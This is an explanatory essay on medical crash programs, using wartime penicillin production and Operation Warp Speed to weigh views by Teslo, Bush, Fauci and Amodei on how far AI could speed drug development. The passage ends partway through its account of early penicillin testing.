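# Crash Programs in Medicine: What Wartime Penicillin and Operation Warp Speed Show About Speeding Up Science

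## How medicines are normally developed and what a crash program changes

A crash program is an urgent effort that spends far more than usual to finish far sooner. Governments have mounted such programs in medicine during wars and epidemics, when a treatment that arrives in ten years does little for people who are ill now. Two of the best known are wartime penicillin and Operation Warp Speed.

Penicillin is an antibiotic made by a mold, and before the Second World War nobody could make more than laboratory quantities of it. During the war, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid universities and companies to solve urgent military problems, helped turn it into a mass-produced drug. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, list penicillin among the agency's results, along with radar and a malaria treatment, although medical research took less than 5 percent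 of the agency's budget.

In May 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defense departments to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The goal was 300 million doses, the first of them by January 2021, and the departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Two vaccines had permission for emergency use that December, less than a year after scientists read the virus's genetic code.

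### The ordinary route

Researchers usually start developing a medicine by choosing a target, the molecule in the body or on a germ that the drug or vaccine should act on. For the COVID-19 vaccines, the target was the spike protein, which the virus uses to get into human cells. Choosing the target and finding or designing a candidate that acts on it make up the discovery stage, which often lasts one to five years for vaccines, according to *Immune Mechanisms and Translational Study Design in Viral Vaccine Development*. Researchers then do preclinical work, testing the candidate in cells and animals for harm and for signs of promise. For a vaccine, a promising sign is an immune response that ought to protect the animals.

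Human trials then come in three phases. In phase 1, a small group, usually fewer than 100 healthy volunteers, takes the product at increasing doses so that researchers can see the side effects. Phase 2 enrolls between a few dozen and a few hundred people and provides the first real evidence on whether the product works. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand people, and in vaccine trials these include people at increased risk of infection. If the results are good, the company applies to the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA reviews the manufacturing process as well as the trial data, so a company has to make some of the product before approval, but it normally waits until after approval to start large-scale production.

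Each trial needs an endpoint, the outcome that researchers measure, such as infection, a fracture, or death. These outcomes can take years to appear, so researchers sometimes substitute a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurable sign such as an antibody level. But a product can improve the surrogate without helping the patient. Companies also use surrogates to identify weak candidates. Phase 1 used to be mainly a safety check, but Chancellor (2024) reports in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* that companies increasingly enroll patients at this stage and look for early signs of benefit, so that they can drop doubtful drugs before the expensive trials. The share of candidates that pass phase 1 fell from over 75 percent in 2006–08 to below 40 percent in 2021–23.

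Developing a medicine takes an average of 14 years from first idea to launch, including 8 to 10 years between the first dose in a human and approval, according to Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*. Vaccines are not much quicker. *The role of bacterial vaccines in the fight against antimicrobial resistance* gives an average of 11 years from the preclinical stage. Clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

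The regulator's review takes up surprisingly little of this time. The FDA's review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 months since 1992, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026). Enrolling participants takes longer, at 16.3 months in 2025, Applied Clinical Trials reports. More time passes between trials, while a company studies its data, finds money or decides what to do next. Those gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) from the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs trials for drug makers.

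*Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* shows that infectious-disease medicines registered by European regulators over a ten-year period spent a median of 7.3 years in clinical development. The times ranged from eight months for two COVID-19 vaccines to more than 18 years for oritavancin, an antibiotic for skin infections. Oritavancin took so long partly because its makers had to adjust the manufacturing process several times.

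### Most candidates fail

The success rate is the share of candidates entering human trials that eventually win approval. At Chancellor's rates for 2014 to 2023, about 473 of every 1,000 candidates would pass phase 1. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate, 28 percent, and would leave 132. About 73 would pass phase 3, and the regulator would approve 67, for an overall success rate of 6.7 percent.

Schuhmacher and colleagues found a rate of 14.3 percent, more than twice as high, probably mostly because the two analyses count different things. Chancellor treats every pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate program, so a drug tested against five cancers that works against one counts as one success and four failures. Schuhmacher and colleagues count each drug once, as a success if it ever won a first approval. They also include only 18 large companies, whose individual rates range from 8 to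 23 percent. For vaccines, CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* gives 9.7 percent. The figure commonly cited in the industry, one in ten, is reasonable as a rough estimate.

The success rate has been low for decades. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, pooled published estimates going back to 1963 and found that between 80 and 91 percent of candidates had failed throughout. They attribute 77 percent of the failures to biology, meaning that the drug was unsafe, did not work or behaved badly in the body. Several of them belong to groups that campaign against animal testing, and the properties they put in this category are the ones animal tests are supposed to check. Still, the industry's own analysts agree that the success rate is low.

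### Why the steps run one after another

Given these odds, it makes sense to run the steps in order. Two vaccine companies told GAO that they do this partly to limit financial risk, because each phase is expensive, especially the later ones, and each shows more clearly whether the next is likely to succeed. By Chancellor's rates, a candidate has about one chance in fifteen of approval at the start of phase 1 and about one in two once it reaches phase 3. A company that waits for the phase 2 result can spend phase 3 money only on candidates with much better odds.

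*Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* covers nine startups that brought a biologic (a medicine derived from living cells) to approval on their own. On average, they raised $124 million before their first human trial, $279 million between the start of phase 2 and the start of phase 3, and $697 million from then until approval. A few very expensive programs pull up the last average. The median for that final stage was $173 million, lower than the $246 million median for the stage before it, so costs don't always rise with each phase. Filipova and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly three quarters of the industry's research spending goes on failures.

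The sequence also protects people. If a product harms some of the first hundred volunteers, researchers can stop before thousands more take it.

### The critical path

Developing a medicine takes longer when each step waits for the one before. In an invented example, a new vaccine needs a 24-month final trial, a 10-month regulatory review and a factory that takes 18 months to build. A company that waits for approval before building the factory needs 52 months to complete all three steps. If it starts building on the day the trial begins, the factory is finished before the trial ends and the total falls to 34 months.

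| Step | Length | One after another | Overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final trial | 24 months | months 0–24 | months 0–24 |
| Review | 10 months | months 24–34 | months 24–34 |
| Factory | 18 months | months 34–52 | months 0–18 |
| Large-scale production can start | | month 52 | month 34 |

The impatient company saves a year and a half, although no step has gone faster and nobody has learned anything new about the disease.

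A project's critical path is the chain of dependent steps that sets its total length. For the impatient company, it consists of the trial and then the review, because the regulator needs the trial's results. The factory is off the path, with 16 months to spare. If an engineer found a way to build factories in half the time, the cautious company would save nine months, but the impatient company would save none, because its factory would have stood idle anyway. A shorter trial would help both companies, but it would help the impatient one only up to a point. If the trial shrank from 24 months to 6, the trial and review together would take 16 months, and the 18-month factory would become that company's critical path. The time an improvement saves therefore depends on which step it shortens and what other work is happening at the same time.

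Overlapping the steps requires at-risk spending, which is money spent on a later step before the earlier step has shown that it will be needed. Suppose the factory costs $200 million and can't be used for any other product. If the drug has a 50% chance of approval at the start of phase 3, the impatient company should expect to waste about $100 million to gain its 18 months. If it started building at the beginning of phase 1, when the chance of approval is one in fifteen, the expected waste would be about $187 million. Few companies would take either risk for an ordinary drug, but a government in a pandemic may find both worth the money. Under Operation Warp Speed, the federal government in some cases took on the financial risk of large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running.

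Money cannot remove every delay, though. It can pay for a factory before the trial results are in, because the only reason to wait is the risk of wasting the factory. But a trial in thousands of people has to follow a trial in dozens, because researchers first need to know which dose to give and whether it is safe. Moncef Slaoui, the program's chief scientific adviser, and his team made a similar distinction. Simunaci's *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe* reports that they separated the parts of vaccine development they could accelerate from those they should not.

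### Other ways to save time

A crash program saves some of its time by using work that scientists finished before it began. A platform technology is a reusable way of making vaccines or drugs in which only the part specific to the target changes. In a messenger RNA vaccine, a fatty particle carries genetic instructions into human cells, which then make a harmless piece of the virus that the immune system learns to recognize. To target a new virus, developers rewrite the instructions and can keep much of the rest. Once they have a genetic sequence, they can promptly make thousands of doses, according to *The Covid-19 Vaccine-Development Multiverse* (2020). Safety may also be fairly predictable from one product on a platform to the next. But GAO cautions that the immune response is not, because it differs for each target, so every new vaccine still has to go through trials.

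At the end of the process, US law allows a shortcut called an emergency use authorization, which permits the use of an unlicensed medical product during a declared emergency. The company must provide evidence that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, which is a lower standard than full approval. For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA asked for more than this minimum: phase 3 results that clearly and compellingly demonstrated safety and effectiveness. It also expected the makers to apply for an ordinary license afterward.

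A sponsor with enough money can also develop several rival candidates at once, so that the program does not have to start over if one fails. Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccines built on three platforms.

Hardly any of this requires a new idea about disease. Gross and Sampat quote James Conant, one of the leaders of the American wartime research effort, who thought that research in a crisis has to draw on "the basic knowledge at hand" because there is no time to wait for more. On the face of it, penicillin and the COVID-19 vaccines reached patients early because governments paid for steps to overlap and accepted that some of the money would be wasted. If these programs saved years without waiting for new discoveries, people who hope that greater intelligence, human or artificial, will transform medicine have to consider how much it would add.

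## Three views of what the crash programs show

At least three views about how fast medicine can move bear on these programs. The testing-and-production view is that trials, manufacturing and institutions set the pace of medicine, so better ideas alone save little time. The earlier-knowledge view is that crash programs succeed only where scientists have already made the needed discoveries. The returns-to-intelligence view is that enough intelligence would lead to many more discoveries and eventually ease the other limits too.

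"Returns to intelligence" means how much faster or better a task gets done when the reasoning behind it improves. These returns depend on what else is added along with the reasoning. Intelligence alone means more or better reasoning with no added experiments, money, factories or permissions. Someone can expect little from intelligence alone and still expect a great deal from intelligence combined with laboratories and a budget. Part of the disagreement arises because people are judging different cases.

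### Trials and production set the pace

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Patel said that most clinical trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei speculated that trials would become much faster as AI designed better drugs, and that they might take a year.

Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), objects that this conflates the success rate, which she puts at about 10 percent, with speed, the calendar time a trial takes once it has begun. Better drugs raise the success rate, but speed depends on how quickly a company can enroll 1,000 patients at ten sites, ship temperature-sensitive vials between states and satisfy unclear regulations. It also depends on how long human bodies take to process a drug and develop side effects.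 Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, thinks these factors are largely independent of how good the drug is.

Suppose AI raised the success rate of drugs in trials from one in ten to nine in ten. A company that tested ten drugs could expect nine approvals instead of one, a huge gain for patients. But if the trials take six years, patients would still wait six years for the first of those drugs.

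Teslo questions how AI could predict a drug's success with enough certainty to make its trials a formality. Large, late trials mainly check whether a drug works, while small, early ones also teach researchers how the drug and the disease behave in people. Most AI systems for drug development have learned mainly from data on animals and on cells in dishes, which are imperfect guides to patients. To predict trial results with near certainty, these systems would need far more human data, and they can improve only as fast as trials supply it.

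She adds that even an excellent drug has to show a benefit on some endpoint, even if that endpoint takes a long time to occur. Osteoporosis trials have to run long enough for patients to have fractures. A trial of a treatment for aging might have to follow large numbers of people for decades.

Slow trials also affect which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study that compared research on blood cancers and solid tumors. The FDA accepted short-term surrogate endpoints in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumors. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money. The study estimated that bringing a therapy to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23 percent. If AI improved every drug but trials did not change, Teslo would expect companies to favor diseases with quick endpoints and research on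 aging to lag behind.

The argument, widened to include manufacturing, runs roughly like this:

1. A medicine helps patients only after researchers have tested it in people, regulators have allowed it and somebody has made enough of it.
2. The length of those steps depends mostly on biology, recruitment, construction and rules, and very little on how cleverly somebody designed the medicine.
3. Those steps take up most of the years between the first idea and the patient.
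4. So better design alone would save few of those years, although more candidates would succeed.

Teslo's essay is about trials, with little about factories. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (2021) better supports the production half of the view. In it, Gross and Sampat argue that in a crisis, getting a technology into use matters as much as the research behind it, which can justify at-risk spending on production.

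The second premise is probably too strong. Teslo notes that researchers can stop a trial early if interim data show an overwhelming benefit, though she does not think this would solve the problem of long trials in general. The success rate also affects the time between and after trials, because companies wait in large part due to the risk of failure. A company that was nearly sure of its drug could build the factory during the final trial without needing a government to cover the loss. Better drugs would therefore shorten the whole project even if every trial took as long as before.

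An August 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI, extends the argument to research that comes before any trial. Its writer, who trained in neuroscience, starts with AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted shapes for every protein in the human body. Researchers had taken some 50 years to work out about half of them. AlphaFold succeeded because biologists had already built a huge, clean collection of known shapes, the developers knew exactly what kind of answer they wanted, and scientists could check it.

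Cancer offers none of these advantages. The term covers more than 200 diseases, a treatment could be anything from a small molecule to a living cell, and nobody has recorded how most tumors develop inside a living body. A biopsy captures some of a tumor's cells at one moment, and measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers cannot watch the same cells change. They can watch cells grow in a dish, but a dish leaves out most of the body. The missing data has to come from living things, so researchers can collect it only as fast as those things grow and age. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that researchers studying primate lifespan have no practical way to scale up the measurement.

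More robots would help with some of this, but they couldn't shorten the wait for a monkey to grow old. Robots already do simple laboratory tasks, and companies have begun to run experiments in bulk to produce training data for AI. Kimmel expects people to keep doing the delicate work for now, because so much of it involves small decisions based on faint signals.

Teslo expects AI to design better drug candidates, and the Transformer writer thinks it could greatly improve the choice of experiments. But Teslo wants to reform the trials themselves, starting with the early ones. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator only receives a notification, though it can still inspect or stop a study. American companies usually have to satisfy both an ethics board and the FDA before the first dose. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites start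 dosing patients about twice as fast. This is weak evidence for the exact figure, but a rule like Australia's could save time without any new insight into disease.

### The discoveries came first

Vannevar Bush headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War. In *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945), he wrote that the medical advances of the war had been possible "only because we had a large backlog of scientific data" from basic research in the years before it. Most of the war research, he said, had applied existing knowledge. He credited penicillin, the sulfa drugs (an older group of antibacterial medicines), the insecticide DDT, better vaccines and better hygiene for the fall in the US Army's death rate from disease, from 14.1 per thousand in the First World War to 0.6 in the Second.

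Anthony Fauci (2021), in *The story behind COVID-19 vaccines*, made nearly the same argument 76 years later. People kept asking Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, how anyone could make a vaccine in under a year. He answered that the work had begun decades before January 10, 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. It started with research on RNA vaccines and on how to hold a viral protein in the shape that best provokes the immune system.

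The economists Gross and Sampat note that both the wartime effort and the COVID-19 vaccines depended on basic research done before the crisis. For the vaccines, this was research on messenger RNA.

The conclusion for crash programs follows in a few steps:

1. Basic discoveries often come from unexpected places, and nobody can schedule them.
2. An urgent program therefore cannot count on making the basic discoveries it needs.
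3. Wartime penicillin and the COVID-19 vaccines both rested on discoveries from before the emergency.
4. So a crash program can succeed only where the needed discoveries already exist, and its official length leaves out most of the work.

Bush still considered the programs important. He believed penicillin had gone from the early laboratory stage to mass use in "a fraction of the time" it would have taken without government leadership, and that government support had enormously accelerated the search for malaria drugs. He argued that coordination and money work well for developing a discovery once somebody has made it.

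Both men had a reason to stress the earlier work. Bush was asking the president for public money for basic research in peacetime, and Fauci's institute had paid for some of the science he described. This doesn't make them wrong, but neither was trying to work out how to divide the credit between the discoveries and the programs.

A more serious problem is that two successes cannot show that earlier discoveries were necessary. A fair test would also include urgent, well-funded programs that failed because the knowledge was missing. Gross and Sampat list failed crisis programs among the topics economists still need to study. Fauci's editorial describes one possible case, HIV research, which led to the protein-shaping method behind the COVID-19 vaccines but has not yet produced a successful HIV vaccine despite years of sophisticated work. Evidently, scientists can have a method, money and an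 urgent reason and still lack knowledge they need.

This view also leaves open how quickly a more intelligent civilization could build up the stock of knowledge. Bush thought that "the real ceiling" on new scientific knowledge was the number of trained scientists, and that the speed of advance on any frontier depended on how many able people were exploring it. If he was right, a large supply of artificial scientists should speed up discovery a good deal. A reader could accept everything Bush and Fauci say about crash programs and still agree more with Amodei than with Teslo.

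### Intelligence could loosen the limits

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks what would happen if AI became smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and ran as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He argues that the limits of the physical world would keep it from transforming the world in days. He proposes studying the returns to intelligence as economists study the returns to labor or land. More thinking may add little in a field that has run out of data, just as hiring more pilots adds little to an air force that has run out of planes.

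He names five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
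- People impose constraints, including laws on clinical trials and a reluctance to change habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Much of this resembles what Teslo and the Transformer writer argue, but Amodei differs from them on how the limits will change. He thinks most are firm in the short run but will loosen over time, because intelligence can be applied to the limits themselves. This might lead to ways of learning from cells in a dish what now requires a live animal, instruments that collect the missing data, or improvements in how societies run trials.

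His forecast rests on a claim about where progress comes from. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a broadly useful tool, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Examples include CRISPR, which lets researchers edit genes, and messenger RNA vaccines. The full argument looks something like this:

1. A small number of major discoveries drives most progress in biology.
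2. Talent limits how often they happen, so powerful AI could make them at least ten times as frequent.
3. Most of them do not depend on each other, so researchers could pursue many at once.
4. Medicines that work very well get through trials quickly, and AI would produce more of them.
5. So AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei gives three reasons for the second premise. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Scientists could often have made the discoveries sooner. For example, they had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. And the successful projects were often small efforts that few people believed in, so money cannot have been the main factor.

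These are reasonable clues, but each has another explanation. A researcher who has made one famous discovery gets better laboratories and students, which help with the next. Many small, unpromising projects fail and are forgotten. Amodei also says that a lack of support from other scientists often delayed these discoveries for years, and gives messenger RNA vaccines as an example. There, somebody already had the idea but needed money and colleagues. Wiser funders might have provided both, but more intelligence in the inventor's laboratory would not have been enough.

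The forecast also depends on faster progress outside the major discoveries, even if those increase tenfold. If major discoveries accounted for half of progress and the other half continued at its old pace, ten years would bring about 55 years' worth (50 from the faster half and 5 from the slower one), and five years would bring about 27. Nearly everything else would have to speed up too to reach the upper end of Amodei's range. He thinks it would, because he believes the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries.

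He does not think a tenfold speedup is necessarily the maximum, but he is very skeptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one. Researchers have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce, and each round takes time.

Amodei blames much of the delay in clinical trials on weak drugs. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it is worth taking. Stronger effects can be detected with fewer participants. In a simple trial that compares two group averages, doubling the size of the effect cuts the number of participants needed to about a quarter. This gives Amodei a partial answer to Teslo, since it takes less time to recruit 250 people than 1,000. But each participant may still have to stay in the trial just as long, so a stronger drug saves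 more time when recruitment, rather than follow-up, takes up most of the trial.

The COVID-19 vaccines are his main example. He writes that regulators approved the messenger RNA vaccines in nine months, far faster than usual, and arguably should have done so in about two. The approval was an emergency authorization, not a full license. He does not say which steps he would have cut, but his larger forecast doesn't depend on approval in two months. He thinks even a year from start to finish for each drug would be quick enough for a transformation within a decade, provided researchers worked on many drugs at once and needed only a few attempts at each.

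Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a virtual biologist that plans experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants and invents new methods. He says people most often misunderstand him to mean a tool for analyzing data. Such a system would use laboratories, animals, volunteers and money, probably more of them than biology uses now. Teslo could be right that better drug design leaves trial speed largely unchanged, and Amodei could also be right that large numbers of artificial biologists would transform medicine.

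Amodei gave more attention to regulators in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He expects them to receive many more drug candidates because of AI, including some for diseases that nobody has treated successfully and some of entirely new kinds. A candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. That figure must include the trials, since the FDA's own review takes under a year. Amodei attributes part of this time to rules that assume drugs often don't work and often have serious side effects. He told Patel in February that the pipeline would get "jammed up," and in the essay he says this will happen unless governments change the pipeline.

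He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of slow experiments, so that companies can use the methods as soon as they work. His candidates for replacement include:

- some of the animal tests for poisonous effects, which companies now run in more than one species
- some of the work of finding the right dose, using models of how the body handles a drug and how the drug acts on the body
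- part of the comparison group in a trial, using a "synthetic control arm" built from existing data
- long waits for clinical outcomes, using new surrogate endpoints, especially in aging and diseases of the brain

He also asks for more flexible forms of accelerated approval for treatments that work very well "out of the blue." All of these proposals need a regulator's permission, and several would need human data to show that the AI method is reliable, which leads back to Teslo's loop. Transformer's writer calls this circular, since AI could help validate the markers that would shorten trials, but would first have to learn from trials running at today's speed.

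### What all three accept

None of these writers thinks that reasoning can remove all the waiting. Amodei says that experiments may have an "irreducible" length, and admits in a footnote that if AI doubled the human lifespan within a decade, people might not know it by then. Teslo makes the same point about trials of treatments for aging. Fauci notes that the COVID-19 vaccine trials reached their endpoints quickly because the virus was spreading so widely. With fewer infections, the trials would have taken longer. Bush thought people had to wait for discoveries, which nobody could produce to order.

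There is also broad agreement about data. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's 2024 essay, Niko McCarty agrees with Amodei that the main obstacles in the laboratory are slow experiments and the complexity of living things. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, can take a week. A human cell divides about once a day. Biologists often have to test a plant gene in a common bacterium to find out whether it will work there. McCarty argues that biologists need faster experiments and better measurements before AI can reach its full potential in biology.

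Ingenuity could still provide some of McCarty's remedies. The standard laboratory bacterium divides every 20 minutes, but a species from a salt marsh in Georgia divides every 9.4 minutes, and switching to it could shorten many experiments. Some waiting times that seem fixed by nature result from the organism or method researchers use.

Teslo and Amodei both think that bureaucracy adds to the time biology requires, and both want more surrogate endpoints. But Teslo wants more early human trials, and wants them to start sooner, because she sees them as the source of the knowledge that AI lacks. Amodei hopes that better models will let companies run fewer and smaller trials.

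### Where they part

The history of the crash programs can help with most of the remaining disagreements, which come down to seven questions.

1. What held penicillin back before the war? If the discovery was complete and only the factories were missing, the case favors the testing-and-production view. But if large-scale production itself needed new ideas, cleverer people might have found them sooner.

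2. Where did Operation Warp Speed save its time? Teslo's argument suggests looking at money, overlapping steps and quick recruitment. Amodei would add that the vaccines worked extremely well, which made their benefit easy to see.

3. How much did the programs depend on earlier discoveries, and could scientists have made those discoveries earlier? Bush and Fauci show that the programs used old knowledge. They do not show that it had to take decades to accumulate, and Amodei's forecast requires that much of it did not.

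4. Could better judgment have replaced parallel bets? A sponsor that could pick the winner in advance would save the cost of the rival candidates, though it would save time only if they had been slowing the winner down. Teslo doubts that anyone could predict so well without much more human data.

5. How short can human testing be? Amodei's two months for a COVID-19 vaccine and the years that an osteoporosis trial spends waiting for fractures are very far apart. The answer may depend on the disease more than on anybody's intelligence.

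6. What risks did the programs accept, and who bore them? A government can save time by risking its money or by asking patients to accept less evidence of safety. Better predictions could make either risk smaller, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and on whose behalf.

7. How much time could AI remove from the whole process? Teslo expects the slowest step to hold back the rest. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around the slow steps, one after another, and thinks the important question is how long that would take.

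## Was penicillin held back by discovery or by production?

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in September 1928, and the first factory to produce it in large tanks opened in March 1944. The American crash program took up less than three of the fifteen and a half years in between, and for most of the remaining years hardly anyone was working on penicillin.

### Fleming and the Oxford group

Fleming, a bacteriologist at St. Mary's Hospital in London, came back from a holiday and found mold on a dish of staphylococci, bacteria that cause boils and abscesses. No bacteria were growing near the mold. The liquid it grew in also killed several other dangerous bacteria, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. Fleming's two assistants tried to isolate the active substance, but it was so unstable that they got only crude solutions. Others, including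 Harold Raistrick, a professor of biochemistry, also tried and failed. Fleming's 1929 paper barely mentioned treating patients, and for some years penicillin's main use was helping bacteriologists separate one kind of bacteria from another.

Short (2021) notes in *Antibacterial Warfare* that Fleming's paper reported no test in an infected animal. Fleming had shown that penicillin killed bacteria in a dish and did not poison rabbits or white blood cells. Few scientists took much notice of the paper for the next nine years.

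In 1938 Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and Norman Heatley were studying natural antibacterial substances at Oxford. Chain reviewed the known ones and chose three for closer study, including penicillin. Heatley found a way to measure penicillin in liquids too weak for ordinary chemical tests. He also worked out how to draw it from the mold liquid into a solvent and then back into water, which gave the team a stable but impure product. In 1940 they found that injecting crude extracts protected mice from deadly streptococcal infections. The choice of mice was lucky, because guinea pigs react badly to penicillin.

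To treat people, the team had to process up to 500 liters of mold liquid a week. They grew the mold in baths, bedpans, milk churns and food tins, and paid young women £2 a week to look after it. On February 12, 1941, they gave penicillin to Albert Alexander, a 43-year-old policeman with huge abscesses on his face and in his lungs. Within days he had improved remarkably, but the penicillin ran out and he died. Doctors were so short of the drug in these years that they recovered it from patients' urine and reused it, according to *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*.

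Later patients did better. By the summer of 1941 the Oxford group had good evidence that penicillin worked, but could not make enough for proper trials. British chemical companies were busy with the war, so Florey and Heatley went to the United States.

### How American output rose

They reached a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, on July 14, and work began the next day, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics*. The laboratory specialized in fermentation, the use of molds and other microbes to make chemicals. Florey also visited his old friend A. N. Richards, a pharmacologist who had just become chairman of the Committee on Medical Research, the new medical branch of the Office of Scientific Research and Development.

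The committee had no laboratories of its own. It took its priorities from the military and invited proposals from universities, companies and hospitals (Gross and Sampat, 2025, *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*). Panels of medical researchers and officers gave each proposal a letter grade, and the committee usually followed their advice. Its staff then organized meetings, passed progress reports between groups, and expanded or ended projects as results came in. Contractors often began work weeks or months before they had a signed contract (Gross and Sampat, 2021, *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*). The committee spent about $400 million in 2024 dollars on roughly 570 contracts, about what four hours of military operations cost during the war.

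Little of this money went into growing penicillin. Gross and Sampat (2020) say in *Organizing Crisis Innovation* that the committee gave the Peoria laboratory some funding but otherwise acted mainly as a recruiter and go-between, while the companies paid for their own work.

The first big improvement came from changing the mold's food. Within weeks, Andrew Moyer at Peoria got more penicillin by replacing the sucrose in the Oxford recipe with lactose. He then added corn steep liquor, a by-product of processing corn, and output rose tenfold. Adding it took no special insight into penicillin, because the laboratory was looking for uses for the liquor and tried it in nearly all of its fermentation work.

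The next problem was space. At Oxford the mold grew as a layer on top of the liquid, so making more penicillin meant filling more shallow vessels. In deep-tank fermentation, workers stir the liquid and pump air through it so that the mold can grow throughout it. But Florey's mold produced only traces of penicillin this way, so Kenneth Raper's group at Peoria had to test other strains until they found one that produced an acceptable amount.

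Good strains were rare. Charles Thom, the USDA's leading mold expert, had a collection of 1,000 *Penicillium* strains, and only one besides the Oxford strain made penicillin, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*. People sent soil samples to Peoria from around the world, but the best strain, which made six times as much penicillin as Fleming's, came from a moldy cantaloupe in a local market. Scientists at the Carnegie Institution then used X-rays to produce a better mutant, and a group at the University of Wisconsin improved that mutant with ultraviolet light.

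Companies still had to make the process work in a factory. Air bubbling through corn steep liquor caused severe foaming until the drug company Squibb found a chemical that stopped it. The tanks needed new cooling and stirring systems, and purification could lose as much as two-thirds of the penicillin. Some of the knowledge already existed, because Pfizer had been growing another mold in deep tanks to make citric acid since 1923, as Swann (1983) notes in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*. Growing the penicillin mold in tanks cut the cycle from six days to three, according to Time's *Penicillin Production*.

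Accounts differ on how freely the companies shared what they learned. *Alexander Fleming* describes an unprecedented free exchange of technical information. *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation* (Sampat, 2022) describes less cooperation. When Bush met four companies in October 1941, three would not commit to sharing, and the fourth, Merck, worried about antitrust law. They became more willing that December, just after Pearl Harbor, when they heard about the corn steep results. Merck and Squibb agreed in 1942 to exchange information and own inventions jointly, and Pfizer joined them later that year. But Bush was still complaining in 1943 that the companies had not made their manufacturing methods generally available. Albert Elder, who coordinated the government's production program, later said that a freer exchange would have sped up the work. Sampat's account is more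 convincing because it draws on what officials wrote and said about the companies they dealt with.

The War Production Board, which controlled scarce industrial materials, took over the expansion in 1943. It considered about 175 companies, chose about 20 and gave them priority for building supplies. Private companies paid nearly three-quarters of the $30 million spent on plants, helped by tax rules that let them write off the cost quickly. The companies therefore took on much of the at-risk spending, but the government was their main customer during the war and paid their costs plus a profit. Pfizer opened the first large tank plant, in Brooklyn, on March 1, 1944.

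The table gives annual US output from the American Chemical Society. The patient numbers assume a million units each, a wartime rule of thumb.

| Year | Output, billion units | Patients this could treat | Cost of 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 21,000 | $20 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 1.7 million | |
| 1945 | more than 6,800 | 6.8 million | under $1 |
| 1949 | 133,229 | 133 million | under 10 cents |

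By 1944 there was enough for the military, and on March 15, 1945, penicillin went on sale through ordinary American pharmacies.

Most of the wartime increase in penicillin output probably came from using more and larger vessels. According to Gross and Sampat, companies made about 40 million units a month in 1942 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945, about 16,000 times as much. A strain six times as productive and a growing cycle half as long would explain a twelvefold rise, and the later mutants and better purification must have added to this. Early producers used one-liter flasks, while the later tanks held 10,000 gallons, or almost 38,000 liters.

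Yet those tanks would have produced almost no penicillin with Florey's mold. A government that spent heavily on tank plants in the summer of 1941 would have wasted much of its money unless somebody also found a better strain. Construction became the slow step only after the research at Peoria had succeeded.

### Testing with scarce doses

Production limited the pace of clinical testing until 1943. The companies agreed to let the medical committee control the whole supply, and the committee gave penicillin to a small group of approved investigators. In March 1942 there was enough for one American patient, Ann Miller in New Haven, who recovered from a streptococcal infection. Doctors treated ten more people by June. That November they gave penicillin to 13 people burned in the Cocoanut Grove nightclub fire in Boston, but the doses were too small for anyone to tell how much it had helped.

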